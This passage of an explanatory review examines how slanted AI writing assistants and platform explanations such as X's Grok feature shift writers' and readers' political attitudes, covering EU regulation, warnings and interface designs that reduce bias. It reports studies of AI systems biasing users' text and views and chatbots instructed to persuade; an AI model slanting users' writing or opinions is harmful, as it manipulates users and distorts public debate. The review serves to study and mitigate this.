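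Each simulation also assumes that everyone uses the same model. If half the people in the worked example had an AI with a neutral point of 0.7 and the other half had one with 0.3, the average wouldn't move. Competition between today's companies may not balance out bias in this way, because Tsirtsis and colleagues found largely similar biases in models from five families, perhaps because their training data overlap. But users can change a model's bias with instructions. When the researchers told Gemma to support conservative views, its bias in favour of abortion weakened and, with stronger instructions, reversed.

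The model leaves out news, election campaigns and conversations outside the network. If people in the worked example moved a fifth of the weight they place on their neighbours to a news source that stayed at 0.5, the long-run shift would fall from 0.064 to about 0.041, roughly the same as the one-off bias. News could equally push opinion in the AI's direction, and a single dramatic event might matter more than either. The rounds also don't correspond to days or months, so the model can't predict how quickly opinion would change.

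The model also leaves out any direct effect of the AI on the writer's own attitude. The AI's edits change what readers see, while the writer's opinion changes only through other people's posts. The co-writing experiments suggest that a slanted assistant can shift its user's attitude. If that shift lasted and also occurred with ordinary assistants, it would add to the effect in the model. But the model doesn't depend on it, so public opinion could shift through edited posts even if writing with AI never changed the writer's mind.

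### Do readers respond to AI-assisted text?

In the model, readers give edited and unedited posts the same weight. Röttger and colleagues tested this assumption in two experiments with 8,798 British adults, who read paragraphs that people in the earlier study had written about political proposals with and without AI.

In the larger experiment, 7,996 people rated their agreement with each of five proposals on a 100-point scale before and after reading a paragraph. Two of the five paragraphs were by people writing alone, two were AI-assisted, and one was on an unrelated topic. The AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers 1.41 points further towards the position in the text than the unassisted ones did.

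The other experiment measured trust with real money. In each of four rounds, 802 readers received 20p each and could give any part of it to the writer of a paragraph. The researchers told them that the writer would receive three times that amount and could choose to return some of it. In fact, every reader got back 1.5 times what they had given. Readers gave AI-assisted writers an average of 1.56p more than writers who had worked alone.

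Both experiments used 400 pairs of paragraphs, with each pair written by one person about one proposal. In half the pairs, AI assistance had strongly changed earlier readers' impressions of the writer, and in the other half it had barely changed them. When the change was small, AI-assisted writers received only 0.58p more and their paragraphs were not significantly more persuasive. When it was large, they received 2.49p more and moved readers' opinions 2.87 points further. Röttger and colleagues conclude that the effects come from AI that distorts how writers appear, not from AI assistance as such.

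The comparison only partly supports that conclusion, because the researchers selected the pairs instead of varying the distortion themselves. AI changed readers' impressions most when the person's own paragraph was weak, so the pairs with large changes probably include many poor human paragraphs. A clear, informative AI version would easily beat those, even if it represented the writer's position accurately. In a cleaner test, an AI could write two versions of the same person's paragraph, one closer to the original than the other.

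These findings suggest that AI could affect public opinion in a way the model leaves out. AI assistance made paragraphs more persuasive whichever side they took, so if both sides used it equally, much of the effect might cancel out. If one side's supporters used it more, they could gain influence even if the tool had no slant. If the tool were slanted, the posts it edited might also influence readers more than the model assumes. But an extra 1.41 points after reading one paragraph is a small effect, and the experiment doesn't show whether it would last or build up.

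### When a platform explains a post

Platforms can also use AI after someone has published a post, as X does with Grok in its "Explain this post" feature. Readers can still see the original post and compare it with the explanation, but the explanation can include facts that favour one side.

Tsirtsis and colleagues audited this feature with 78 posts about abortion that dated from 2016 and were still online. Half were pro-choice and half pro-life, and each came from a different account. The researchers used X's public instructions to ask Grok to explain each post five times, in three bullet points each time. GPT-5.4 then classified the resulting 1,170 claims as pro-choice, pro-life or neutral.

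For pro-choice posts, 35% of the claims supported the post's side and 10% opposed it. For pro-life posts, more than half supported the post's side and 4% opposed it. The researchers estimated the gap in support at 24 percentage points (95% credible interval 9 to 38), using a statistical model that accounts for repeated claims about the same post.

X's instructions to Grok contain four guidelines for a good explanation, and the researchers tested leaving out each one in turn. A guideline about directly relevant and surprising context made neutral claims more common, while one about scientific evidence made them less common. Another calls for "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary", while remaining objective. "Based" is internet slang for holding an opinion without caring what others think. Adding this guideline to the other three widened the gap in support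 by 20 points (11 to 28). Without it, the gap was not statistically significant.

This guideline doesn't mention abortion, and nothing in the audit shows that X wanted to favour the pro-life side. Grok may have treated the pro-choice position as the mainstream narrative to challenge. The pro-life posts in the sample may also have made claims that were easier to support, but that can't explain why removing the guideline nearly closed the gap, because the posts stayed the same.

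The audit covered one topic and one version of Grok, and used another AI to classify the claims. It also didn't measure whether the explanations changed anyone's mind, although Spiro's experiment with slanted AI summaries in search results makes that plausible. The model's assumption of one shared bias is fairly realistic for a feature like this, since X can affect the explanations for everyone by changing a sentence in the instructions.

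### What EU law covers

Tsirtsis and colleagues argue that this kind of bias is legal in the European Union and that existing regulation is "powerless to mitigate such risks". They base this on the AI Act and the Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms. They are partly right, but they describe the AI Act as not yet in force. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, according to the law firm Cooley, and its obligations have been taking effect in stages. The Act also covers companies outside the EU that sell AI systems there, according to the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

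Their analysis also leaves out Article 5, which bans certain uses of AI. The bans took effect in February 2025, according to DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025). One covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. An accidental slant in an editing tool would probably not meet these conditions. A company that secretly set its assistant to favour one election candidate would come closer. A regulator would still have to show that this affected decisions and that significant harm was likely, and a small shift in survey answers would be weak evidence of either.

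The 2026 amendments don't fill this gap. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) extended the bans in Article 5 to AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, but neither addition concerns influence on opinions. The new bans apply from 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). The AI Act also classes systems intended to influence elections or voting as high-risk, but Tsirtsis and colleagues reason that this is not the stated purpose of a tool for improving posts. Cooley reports that the amendments postponed the duties for high-risk systems.

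Article 50, on transparency, is more relevant. It has applied since 2 August 2026, though providers of generative systems already on the market had until 2 December to start marking their output so that software can detect it. The European Commission's non-binding 2026 guidelines exempt grammar correction and minor polishing, but require a mark when a tool rewrites text in a way that changes its style, structure and meaning. An "Improve my post" button that turned a cautious sentence into an enthusiastic one would probably need to mark the result. Companies that break Article 50 risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

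Providers must normally tell people when they are interacting with an AI, but the European Commission doesn't apply that duty to text auto-completion. It also exempts very short outputs, such as single words, from being marked as AI-generated. A longer suggested sentence could still need a mark, but readers would need special software to detect the mark once the sentence is part of a person's own paragraph.

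Article 50 requires a visible label only on text that informs the public about matters of public interest. A publisher can omit the label if a competent person has reviewed the substance and someone takes editorial responsibility. People who use AI for purely personal purposes don't have to label their posts, and neither do platforms that merely host them. X's explanations probably don't need a visible label either, because the Commission doesn't count an AI news summary as published if only the user who asked for it can see it. Tsirtsis and colleagues are therefore right that most AI-edited posts would carry no visible warning. A label also wouldn't show which side the AI's changes favoured.

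The AI Act has further rules for the most powerful general-purpose models, whose providers must assess and reduce "systemic" risks. Tsirtsis and colleagues think bias in a user's text is unlikely to count as one. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) makes this less certain because, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, it requires providers to always assess the potential for harmful manipulation. ALLAI (2025) lists harm to democratic processes among the other risks the code covers. A company could still argue that an unintended slant is not manipulation. The duty to assess systemic risks applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, which probably excludes the Gemma model in the simulations.

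The DSA applies more directly to a feature like "Explain this post". Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce systemic risks from their services, including harm to civic discourse and elections. Tsirtsis and colleagues doubt that judges would apply this duty to biased edits, partly because disinformation has to be false or misleading. But the DSA lists such harm as a risk in its own right, so a slant could fall under it even if every sentence were true. The duty doesn't cover email programs or word processors, where people do much of their AI-assisted writing.

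Tsirtsis and colleagues also doubt that the EU will enforce its rules against large technology companies, although they cite a €120 million fine against X in 2025 for breaking the DSA. A case about slanted AI text would be harder to prove, because a regulator would need evidence that the slant had affected public debate, which a mathematical model and an audit of 78 posts can't provide. Tsirtsis and colleagues call for a large study of users on a real platform, and the DSA already gives approved researchers a right to platform data for studying systemic risks.

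## Do warnings help?

Few people notice that a writing assistant is slanted, so the simplest remedy would be to tell them. Some companies already show general warnings, such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Williams-Ceci and colleagues found that warning people about a slanted assistant did not measurably protect their views, though the researchers had expected it to. In other experiments, however, a four-sentence warning made a chatbot much less persuasive.

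### Lessons from misinformation research

In a press release, *AI assistants can sway writers’ attitudes, even when they’re watching for bias* (2026), Williams-Ceci explained why the team had expected warnings to help. Earlier research had shown that warning people before they see misinformation, or debriefing them afterwards, can give them "immunity" to it.

The best-known kind of advance warning is psychological inoculation. According to *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, inoculation warns people that someone may try to mislead them and gives them a refutation in advance. Some versions refute one false claim, while others explain a common trick, such as emotional manipulation.

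*Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations* (Biddlestone, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026) tested three videos in surveys of 19,735 people aged 45 and over. Each video explained one manipulation tactic: scapegoating, taking information out of context, or attacking an opponent's character. A control group watched Lionel Messi's football highlights. People who saw one of the three videos were better than the control group at telling manipulative content from other content, naming the tactic, and choosing what to share. The effects were small (d of about 0.08 to 0.38). Even at the top of that range, the average viewer would do better than only about 65% of the control group. Some of the researchers work for Moonshot or Google's Jigsaw, which helped make the videos.

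The surveys asked people to look for manipulation, which they may not do unprompted. *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed* (Wang, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) found less benefit in a setting closer to everyday browsing.

Correcting people afterwards can also help. In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) had people read a misleading AI-written article in favour of trickle-down economics, the idea that tax cuts for companies and the rich benefit everyone. A correction reduced the article's influence on people's reasoning, but only a correction combined with an inoculation removed it.

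A slanted suggestion is harder to correct than a false claim because it may be true. Researchers can refute a false claim about vaccines, but not the statement that some teenagers meet bullies online. The nearest equivalent to a refutation would be to supply the arguments the assistant leaves out, which a simple warning doesn't do.

### A warning before or a debriefing after

Williams-Ceci and colleagues' second experiment involved 1,097 people. The researchers warned some participants about the assistant's bias before they wrote, and debriefed others immediately afterwards. Dolan reports that neither the warning nor the debriefing reduced the shift in attitudes.

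Descriptions of the warning differ. Naaman said the team told people "to be careful, that the AI is going to be (or was) biased". Scientific American describes a warning about possible misinformation, and Science News compares the warning to ChatGPT's standard disclaimer. The wording could matter because people who are told that an AI is biased have more reason to ask what it leaves out. If they are told that it makes mistakes, they may check its facts instead, and a slanted suggestion can be factually correct.

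Williams-Ceci told Dolan that neither the warning nor the debriefing "made any dent" in the shift. But news accounts don't give the size of each group, or the shift in each group with its confidence interval, and the experiment may have been too small to detect a modest benefit. Suppose it had four equal groups of about 274 people: no assistant, assistant only, assistant with a warning, and assistant with a debriefing. Suppose also that the assistant moved attitudes by 0.45 points without either step, and that answers had a standard deviation of 1.2. A warning would then have had to cut the shift by about 0.29 points, or nearly two-thirds, for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

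Adjusting for people's earlier answers would make the test more sensitive. If those answers had a correlation of 0.7 with the later ones, the reduction needed for detection would fall to about 0.2 points, or 45% of the shift. The experiment would still probably have missed a warning that reduced the shift by a quarter. Its result is good evidence that warnings don't solve the problem, but it doesn't rule out a smaller benefit.

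### Warnings about chatbots

Larger experiments have tested warnings about chatbots that openly argue with people. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments in which 3,208 Americans discussed a political issue with a chatbot instructed to change their minds. Some first read a warning that language models can be "prompted" to persuade or manipulate, and may emphasise one side of an issue. Across the two experiments, warnings reduced the change in attitudes by an estimated 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%). They did not significantly reduce trust in generative AI as a whole.

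The true reduction may be smaller than 48%. Orchinik and Rand also calculated that warnings reduced the shift in attitudes by an average of 2.06 points on a 100-point scale. Without a warning, attitudes moved by an average of 8.42 points, so the reduction looks closer to a quarter than a half. This comparison is rough because the two averages weight the topics differently and the 8.42 figure is very imprecise (0.50 to 16.34).

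The smaller of the two experiments was roughly the same size as Williams-Ceci's, with 1,216 participants in three groups. The general warning reduced the change in attitudes by 3.2 points, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.053). An experiment of this size may therefore fail to detect the effect of a warning that probably works.

A vague notice may do much less. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk to ChatGPT about an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves. Without a warning, people's agreement with the belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The drop was almost the same among people who first read that AI systems may show bias despite efforts to make them balanced. The data are consistent with this notice reducing persuasion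 by at most about a sixth.

Other participants read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the political party they opposed, and this reduced persuasion by 23%. Adding details of the political ties of OpenAI's chief executive and a photograph of him with a politician from that party brought the reduction to 28% (16% to 40%).

The general warning in Orchinik and Rand's experiments also didn't name a side, but it mentioned that someone might be using the AI to manipulate people. The ineffective notice presented bias as a flaw developers were trying to fix. People may become more guarded when they suspect a motive than when they expect an occasional error.

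Warnings can also lead people to resist good arguments. DiGiuseppe and Robison had told ChatGPT to stay truthful, so the people who resisted its arguments were more likely to keep a belief that most economists think is wrong.

### Disclaimers and the text people keep

Röttger and colleagues tested whether more specific disclaimers would change how people use AI text. They repeated the writing task from their main experiment with 669 new participants. A control group saw no disclaimer, while the others had to acknowledge one in a pop-up before editing the AI paragraph and again before choosing between it and their own.

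In one test of disclaimers, 160 writers were told that AI tends to make writing clearer and more relevant, the changes writers had said they most welcomed. Another 154 were told about the changes writers liked least, with disclaimers such as "AI tends to make your political opinion seem more extreme", and 185 were told about both. Without a disclaimer, people edited 23.1% of the AI paragraphs and strictly preferred the AI version in 57.8% of cases. None of the disclaimers significantly changed either figure.

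Röttger and colleagues infer that ignorance is unlikely to explain why people prefer AI text, and that warning users can't stop unwelcome distortions from spreading. The second conclusion is too strong. Even if each writer's three paragraphs counted as independent, a comparison between the control group and one disclaimer group could reliably detect a rise in editing from 23% only if it reached about 31%. The disclaimers also described AI's general tendencies rather than its effect on the paragraph on the screen, so a writer could believe the warning and still think that paragraph was fine.

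The experiment measured how people treated the text, not whether their own views had changed. A disclaimer could make writers less likely to believe the text even if they left it unchanged. Someone could also delete an exaggerated sentence after its argument had already influenced them.

### Why might warnings fail?

A general warning doesn't tell a writer which suggestions to doubt. In Vicente and Matute's 2026 experiments with an invented disease, warning people about AI errors reduced the bias they acquired, but participants had a rule for checking each sample, which writers lack. The chatbot experiments are partial evidence against this explanation, because their warnings worked without identifying particular sentences. In one of Orchinik and Rand's experiments, telling people which side the chatbot would take added no significant protection. But those chatbots were openly trying to change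 people's minds, while a writing assistant's slant is hard to see in any single suggestion.

People may also think that a warning applies only to others. Most of Williams-Ceci's participants denied that the assistant had influenced them. Even noticing a bias may not protect people from it. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024), 299 Democrats and Republicans discussed political questions with a chatbot, which was biased for some of them. Recognising the bias didn't reduce its influence, though people who said they knew more about AI were influenced slightly less. The researchers couldn't assign people to notice the bias, so those who did may have differed in other ways or received more obviously biased answers.

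Röttger and colleagues suggest that writers may accept distortion in exchange for clearer prose. That could explain why people keep a paragraph after a warning, but not why their attitudes shift, since a writer can use a well-written sentence without coming to believe it.

Another possibility is that the influence doesn't depend on trusting the AI. Spearing and colleagues gave some people a 174-word passage on why AI text can be biased or false. It lowered their trust in AI-generated information but did not significantly reduce the misleading article's influence. ChatGPT's standard disclaimer had no significant effect on trust or on the article's influence. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports a similar result for messages about public policy, which moved people's views by 9.74 percentage points on average. Labels naming an AI or a human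 as the author did not significantly change this effect, although 94.6% of the people who saw a label believed it.

This explanation fits the idea that writers persuade themselves. A writer who has thought of her own reasons for a view still has them after she learns that the assistant was biased, which would also explain why a debriefing fails. But this can't be the whole answer, because people resisted ChatGPT more when they believed it favoured the other party.

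The difference may lie in what people do after a warning. DiGiuseppe and Robison analysed the conversations and found that people who got the strongest warning wrote more and argued back more. People using a chatbot can put their doubts into words when they reply. Someone who gets an inline suggestion is trying to finish an essay, and can accept the text or keep typing. Warnings may therefore work better for chatbot conversations than for inline suggestions, although nobody has compared the two directly.

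### Warning people as they write

Williams-Ceci suggested to Dolan that people may need a warning "in the moment, alongside the biased suggestions". A writer who reads a warning at the start may have forgotten it by the third paragraph, but would see one beside a suggestion while still deciding whether to accept the suggestion.

No one seems to have tested this idea with slanted suggestions yet. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (Welzel and Vincent, 2026) describes the closest test, which used a tool that shows people, as they type, how similar their text is to an AI's response. Four students thought aloud while using it to write three paragraphs on a topic of their choice. The results suggest that the display can make people more aware of how they reuse AI text. But the test had only four participants and didn't measure attitudes, so it can't show whether that awareness protects people's views.

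Warnings have had some success with AI-generated images. *Labeling AI-generated media online* reports two experiments in which labels beside such images reduced belief in the images' implied claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. This may not extend to AI-written arguments. Learning that a photograph is artificial is a good reason to doubt that the event happened, but an argument about the death penalty isn't wrong just because an AI wrote it.

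A proper trial would compare a warning beside each slanted suggestion with the same warning shown once at the start. It would also include a group shown a neutral symbol beside the suggestions, because any interruption might make people slow down and think. If the assistant normally shifted attitudes by 0.4 standard deviations, researchers would need about 390 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a warning that halved the shift. They would need about 1,570 per group to detect one that reduced it by a quarter.

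Researchers running an experiment know which side the assistant favours, but in an ordinary product someone would have to decide which suggestions deserve a warning, or leave that decision to another AI that might be biased too. Users might also start to ignore frequent warnings. And if an assistant suggests ten reasonable points and eight support the same side, flagging individual suggestions wouldn't work, because the bias is in the overall selection.

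## Can the tools be designed to pass on less bias?

A design change can reduce bias without relying on the writer to notice the bias. Developers can make the model's text less biased, or change the interface to show the text later, in another place or in another form. Researchers have tried both, but they have usually measured the text, readers' impressions or the writer's sense of authorship, and hardly ever what the writer believed afterwards.

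### Changing the model

After finding that disclaimers changed little, Röttger and colleagues tried to change the AI paragraphs themselves. They focused on AI's tendency to make writers seem more politically extreme, because this distortion was large and writers disliked it. A new group of 769 writers each gave their views on three proposals, and an AI drafted paragraphs from their bullet points. For one proposal the AI worked as usual, for another it received an extra instruction, and for the third the researchers used reranking, which picks one of several drafts. Another 2,543 people then read and rated the paragraphs.

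The extra 113-word instruction told the model that AI assistance makes writers seem more extreme, that most writers dislike this, and that it should not distort the writer's stance. AI made writers seem 7.4 points more extreme on a 100-point scale without the instruction and 6.2 points with it, but the reduction was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). The instruction may have helped a little, but more than four-fifths of the distortion remained.

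Instructions seem better at creating a slant than at removing one. Tsirtsis and colleagues reversed Gemma's bias on abortion by telling it to favour the other side, but telling models to keep the user's meaning did not prevent bias. An instruction to favour one side specifies which way to change the text, whereas a model told not to distort the text would need an accurate estimate of how readers will see it.

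Reranking supplies that estimate. It worked in five steps:

1. The researchers trained a reward model on 6,756 paragraphs that readers had rated. It learned to predict where readers would place a paragraph on a scale from 0 (strongly against the proposal) to 100 (strongly in favour).
2. They trained a second reward model on 3,378 sets of bullet points. It learned to predict where readers would place the paragraph that the writer had written from those points.
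3. When a new writer submitted bullet points, the AI wrote ten candidate paragraphs.
4. The software calculated how far each candidate was from the neutral point of 50, and compared this with the predicted distance for the writer's own paragraph.
5. It multiplied the difference by 0.688 if the candidate was more extreme than the writer's paragraph and by 0.448 if it was more moderate. The writer received the candidate with the lowest result.

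Suppose the second model predicts that readers would place the writer's own paragraph at 70, which is 20 points from neutral. A candidate at 76 is 6 points too extreme and gets a penalty of 4.1 (6 × 0.688). A candidate at 61 is 9 points too moderate, but its penalty is 4.0 (9 × 0.448), so the software picks the candidate at 61.

Reranking cut the distortion from 7.4 to 3.4 points, or by 54.6%. But writers strictly preferred the AI version to their own in 48.8% of cases, compared with 58.9% without reranking, probably because reranking also removed some changes that they welcomed. It reduced the AI's boost to how confident writers seemed by 27.3%, and its boost to clarity by 26.9%. Readers who find a writer extreme also tend to find them confident and clear, and the distortions most closely tied to extremity shrank the most.

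Röttger and colleagues think this trade-off may be difficult to resolve fully. However, their software chose drafts by stance alone, so when two drafts matched the writer's stance equally well, it did not favor the clearer one. A rule that also rewarded clarity might keep more of what writers like.

The rule also doesn't account for which side a view is on, because it measures only how strong the view seems. A candidate at 30 is also 20 points from neutral, so it would get no penalty, even though it opposes the proposal and the writer supports it. An AI working from the writer's bullet points will rarely change sides. But the rule would also miss an edit that turned mild opposition into equally mild support, which is the kind of slant that Tsirtsis and colleagues found. Comparing the writer's position directly with the AI text's position would catch it.

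The second reward model's predictions were also rough. They were off by 9.3 points on average, more than the distortion the model was meant to correct, so reranking may have made some paragraphs less faithful while improving the average. Reranking can also add bias, and Arnold and colleagues used a similar method to slant their restaurant-review keyboards.

### Letting the writer go first

Reranking depends on knowing the writer's position, and someone who has typed half a sentence may not have one yet. An assistant could stay hidden until they do, so that its suggestions don't influence them while they search their memory for ideas.

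*Timing Matters* (2025) reports a small test of this. Sixty people listed arguments for a given claim, such as that excessive daytime sleepiness raises the risk of certain health conditions. Half could use GPT-4 from the start, and half had to save three ideas of their own first. The ideas of those who started alone overlapped less with the AI's (0.65 compared with 0.90 on the researchers' similarity score). But they wrote their first three ideas before seeing any of the AI's, which would have lowered the score even if they had copied everything afterwards.

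Two larger experiments from September 2026 tested the approach in more demanding ways. In *Borrowed or kept?* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), people wrote about either banning private cars from city centres or moving to a four-day working week. One group could use the AI panel only after submitting a position and an outline of three to five points. They then had to record at least one disagreement with the AI, judge which side was better founded, and rewrite the text in their own words. The researchers told a second group to adopt the AI's text with minimal changes, while a third group wrote without AI. About 15 to 20 minutes later, everyone wrote an essay on the other topic without AI.

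Raters who didn't know who had used AI scored the reasoning in the later essays from 1 to 7. Among the 659 people in the main analysis, those who had adopted the AI's text scored 0.38 points lower than those who had never had AI (d = −0.28). Those who had started with their own outline did not score lower than the group without AI. The outline, the forced disagreement and the rewriting were tested together, so it is unclear which mattered. The scores also don't measure whether people's opinions were independent, since people can argue well for a view that an assistant has led them to.

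In the other experiment, Yan recruited 240 trainee teachers at a Chinese university (*Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, 2026). In each of 12 classroom scenarios, they chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. Two groups saw recommendations, half of them misleading. In one scenario, a student rarely spoke in class but took notes and finished the work. The misleading recommendation treated the silence as a lack of engagement.

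Trainees who recorded their own answer before seeing the recommendation were less likely to end up with both the misleading plan and the misleading reason (odds ratio 0.40). If 40 in 100 trainees ended up with both after seeing the recommendation first, about 21 in 100 would after answering first. When the recommendation was good, the order made no significant difference to accuracy, though the estimate was slightly lower for those who answered first (odds ratio 0.82, 95% confidence interval 0.60 to 1.13). Yan therefore can't rule out that answering early makes people cling to mistakes.

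A trainee teacher can check advice against the facts of the scenario, but someone forming an opinion on the death penalty can't do so in the same way. Another reason for caution is that in Williams-Ceci's experiment with four topics, the assistant shifted people's views even though everyone had stated an opinion some weeks earlier. A survey answer from weeks ago is a weak commitment, though, and an outline written five minutes ago might hold up better.

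Giving the AI an outline may do more to protect the writer's thinking from bias than to protect the text. In Röttger and colleagues' main experiment, readers' impressions of the writer shifted by an average of 10.2 points when the AI worked from bullet points. That was almost as much as when it had only a numerical rating, and far more than when it had a full paragraph.

### Moving ideas away from the cursor

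Bhat and colleagues recommend showing inline suggestions only when the writer's direction is clear, and putting suggestions that could change the topic, stance or framing in a sidebar. The sidebar suggestions would appear less often, and people could look at them when they chose, without interrupting their own ideas. Zindulka and colleagues propose a similar division for a different reason. They think people would remember the source of an idea better if ideas came from a separate view and only editing help appeared inline.

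In *It Felt a Bit Eerie* (2026), participants liked the idea of getting suggestions when they were stuck, but one would "just want it to stay quiet" when they already had ideas. Software can't easily distinguish these situations. The assistant in *Supporting Without Taking Over* (2026), a tool for writing about gratitude, suggests text after a pause of about a second. Another version waits longer before asking a question, because a long pause may mean that the writer needs guidance, though it may equally mean that the writer is planning.

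Nobody has tested whether putting suggestions in a sidebar keeps users' attitudes from shifting. In the closest evidence, reported by Dolan, inline suggestions shifted views on standardized testing more than a fixed list of arguments did. Keeping arguments out of the draft could therefore help, but a sidebar would keep supplying new arguments, which the fixed list did not.

Two other findings suggest that moving AI suggestions away from the cursor isn't enough. In Hossain and colleagues' study, most of the chatbot's gender bias reappeared in the career plans that students wrote themselves. *AnchoredAI* (2025) compared a chat window with AI comments attached to particular passages. People using the chat often pasted in large blocks of AI text, while those with comments made smaller and more deliberate changes. A sidebar with an "insert" button could therefore pass on more of the AI's text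 than a grey phrase suggested at the cursor.

### Offering a real choice

Bhat and colleagues suggest that tools show several options, with cues about how each would change the surrounding text. A single polished sentence can feel like the obvious way to continue, and writers may keep it because they agree with it. Besides judging whether a sentence is true, writers who see several options have to decide which point they want to make.

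More options from a slanted model may not help. If the assistant in the social media experiment had offered three sentences at once, all three would usually have argued for the same side. Participants could already ask for a different suggestion, and the assistant still shifted their views. Designers would need to make the options contrast, for example by pairing a sentence about bullying with one about friends who live far away. Contrasting suggestions would take longer to read than a single one, and no experiment has yet tested whether they reduce the shift in attitudes.

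### Help with wording only

Another approach is to let the writer supply every argument and use AI only to improve the language. In principle, the writer then chooses all the topics. LinkedIn moved in this direction when it replaced its rewriting button with a proofreader.

Models asked to edit only the wording don't reliably leave the content alone. When Abdulhai and colleagues asked Claude Haiku for a grammar edit of an essay on self-driving cars, it reversed a comparison. Zindulka and colleagues point out that chatbots asked to proofread often suggest improvements to the content as well. Wording and content are also hard to separate, since just removing the word "might" strengthens a claim.

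Software could enforce limits that the model doesn't follow. *Interaction-Required Suggestions for Control, Ownership, and Awareness in Human-AI Co-Writing* (2025) describes interfaces that make the writer act on each suggestion. One of them highlights places where the text could change and gives as little help as possible with what to write there. A determined user could still produce a text written entirely by AI, but would have to inspect and apply every change. According to the paper, such suggestions could still influence people's opinions.

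Giving people key points and a structure instead of a complete answer may also reduce copying. In an experiment by Welzel and Vincent, 47 people wrote about a short story by O. Henry. The AI help was a complete answer for an analysis task, and key points and a structure for a creative task. People who saw the complete answer wrote texts that were more similar to the AI's in wording and sentiment, but the different tasks could explain some of this.

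### Asking questions

An assistant could also ask questions and leave the text to the writer. If someone writes that social media harms teenagers, the assistant could ask "What makes you think so?" instead of suggesting an argument about loneliness. The writer then has to search their own memory, a step that inline suggestions tend to replace.

There is some evidence that questions make people think harder. *Thinking Is Not Writing* (2026) describes an experiment by Danry and colleagues in which people identified logically flawed statements more accurately when AI feedback was phrased as questions than when it gave direct explanations. The paper notes that the role of questions in longer writing needs more research. When Umarova and colleagues offered students either questions or ready-made sentences, the number of new ideas depended mostly on how the students used the help.

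Questions can be slanted too. A writer who answers "How does social media harm teenagers?" will produce one-sided reasons in their own words, even though the question contains no argument. If people persuade themselves by thinking of reasons, answering such a question could influence them more than accepting a suggested sentence. The story-writing experiment on satellites is consistent with this, since attitudes shifted a lot even though the system mostly supplied concrete details.

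### Keeping a record of who wrote what

A record of how a text was written can help later, when the writer or someone else needs to know where an idea came from. In *The HaLLMark Effect*, Hoque, Shelton and colleagues (2023) built an editor that highlights AI-written text in orange and AI-influenced text in green. It also shows how much of the text the user wrote, along with a timeline of writing and prompts. Pointing to an item on the timeline shows the related prompt and passage.

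*Visualization for Human-Centered AI Tools* (2024) reports that HaLLMark encouraged 13 creative writers to evaluate the AI's help from the start of the writing process. The evaluation offers little evidence about bias, because the group was small and the tool was meant to give writers more control and help them follow rules on disclosing AI use. Zindulka and colleagues describe IdeationWeb, a system that marks human and AI ideas with different colours in a diagram like a mind map. That could be more useful for tracing an argument than colouring sentences, because a writer can express an AI's idea in entirely new words.

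Most records would miss some of this influence because people also take up suggested topics in their own words. An editor that only coloured accepted text would show those words as the writer's own. Zindulka and colleagues suggest saving drafts and prompts together and noting where the ideas came from, though they accept that any such record will be incomplete. A record would also need to include rejected suggestions to show whether the AI's suggestions as a whole favoured one side.

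### Feeling like the author

In many studies of writing tools, people report whether the text feels like their own. Several designs do well on this measure. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that people's sense of ownership rose more when a chatbot made them write for themselves or questioned them than when it interrupted them more mildly. *AI in the Writing Process* (2025) found that people using Script&Shift, a purpose-built writing tool, felt slightly more strongly than chatbot users that their essay had kept their original voice.

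These results are weak evidence about bias, because people can feel in full control of a text whose ideas came from an AI, as Bhat and colleagues found. Some designs could increase both writers' sense of ownership and the AI's influence on them. *Who Owns the Text?* (2026) reports that generic AI suggestions lowered this sense of ownership by about one point on a seven-point scale, and that matching the suggestions to a sample of the writer's style restored about 0.43 points. A slanted argument in the writer's style would be harder to recognise as the AI's. If people infer their opinions from what they have written, it might also be more persuasive.

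### What researchers have tested

The table sorts the measures by the strongest kind of evidence available for each. Warnings are included for comparison.

| Evidence | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tested on attitudes | Warning or debriefing | No measurable protection with inline suggestions, but some with chatbots that openly argue |
| Tested on attitudes | List of arguments in place of inline suggestions | Smaller shift than with the assistant |
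| Tested on text or behaviour | Instruction to preserve the writer's stance | No significant reduction in distortion |
| Tested on text or behaviour | Reranking | Distortion cut by 54.6%, but writers liked the text less |
| Tested on text or behaviour | Writer goes first | Less copying of misleading advice, and no loss in later unaided reasoning |
| Tested on text or behaviour | Comments attached to passages | Smaller edits than with a chat window |
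| Tested on text or behaviour | Help with wording only | Edits still changed some claims |
| Tested on text or behaviour | Questions in place of explanations | People spotted more flawed logic |
| Tested on text or behaviour | Authorship records | 13 writers evaluated the AI's help from an early stage |
| Proposed | Sidebar for suggestions that change ideas | None yet |
| Proposed | Contrasting alternatives | None yet |
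| Proposed | Inline suggestions only when the direction is clear | None yet |

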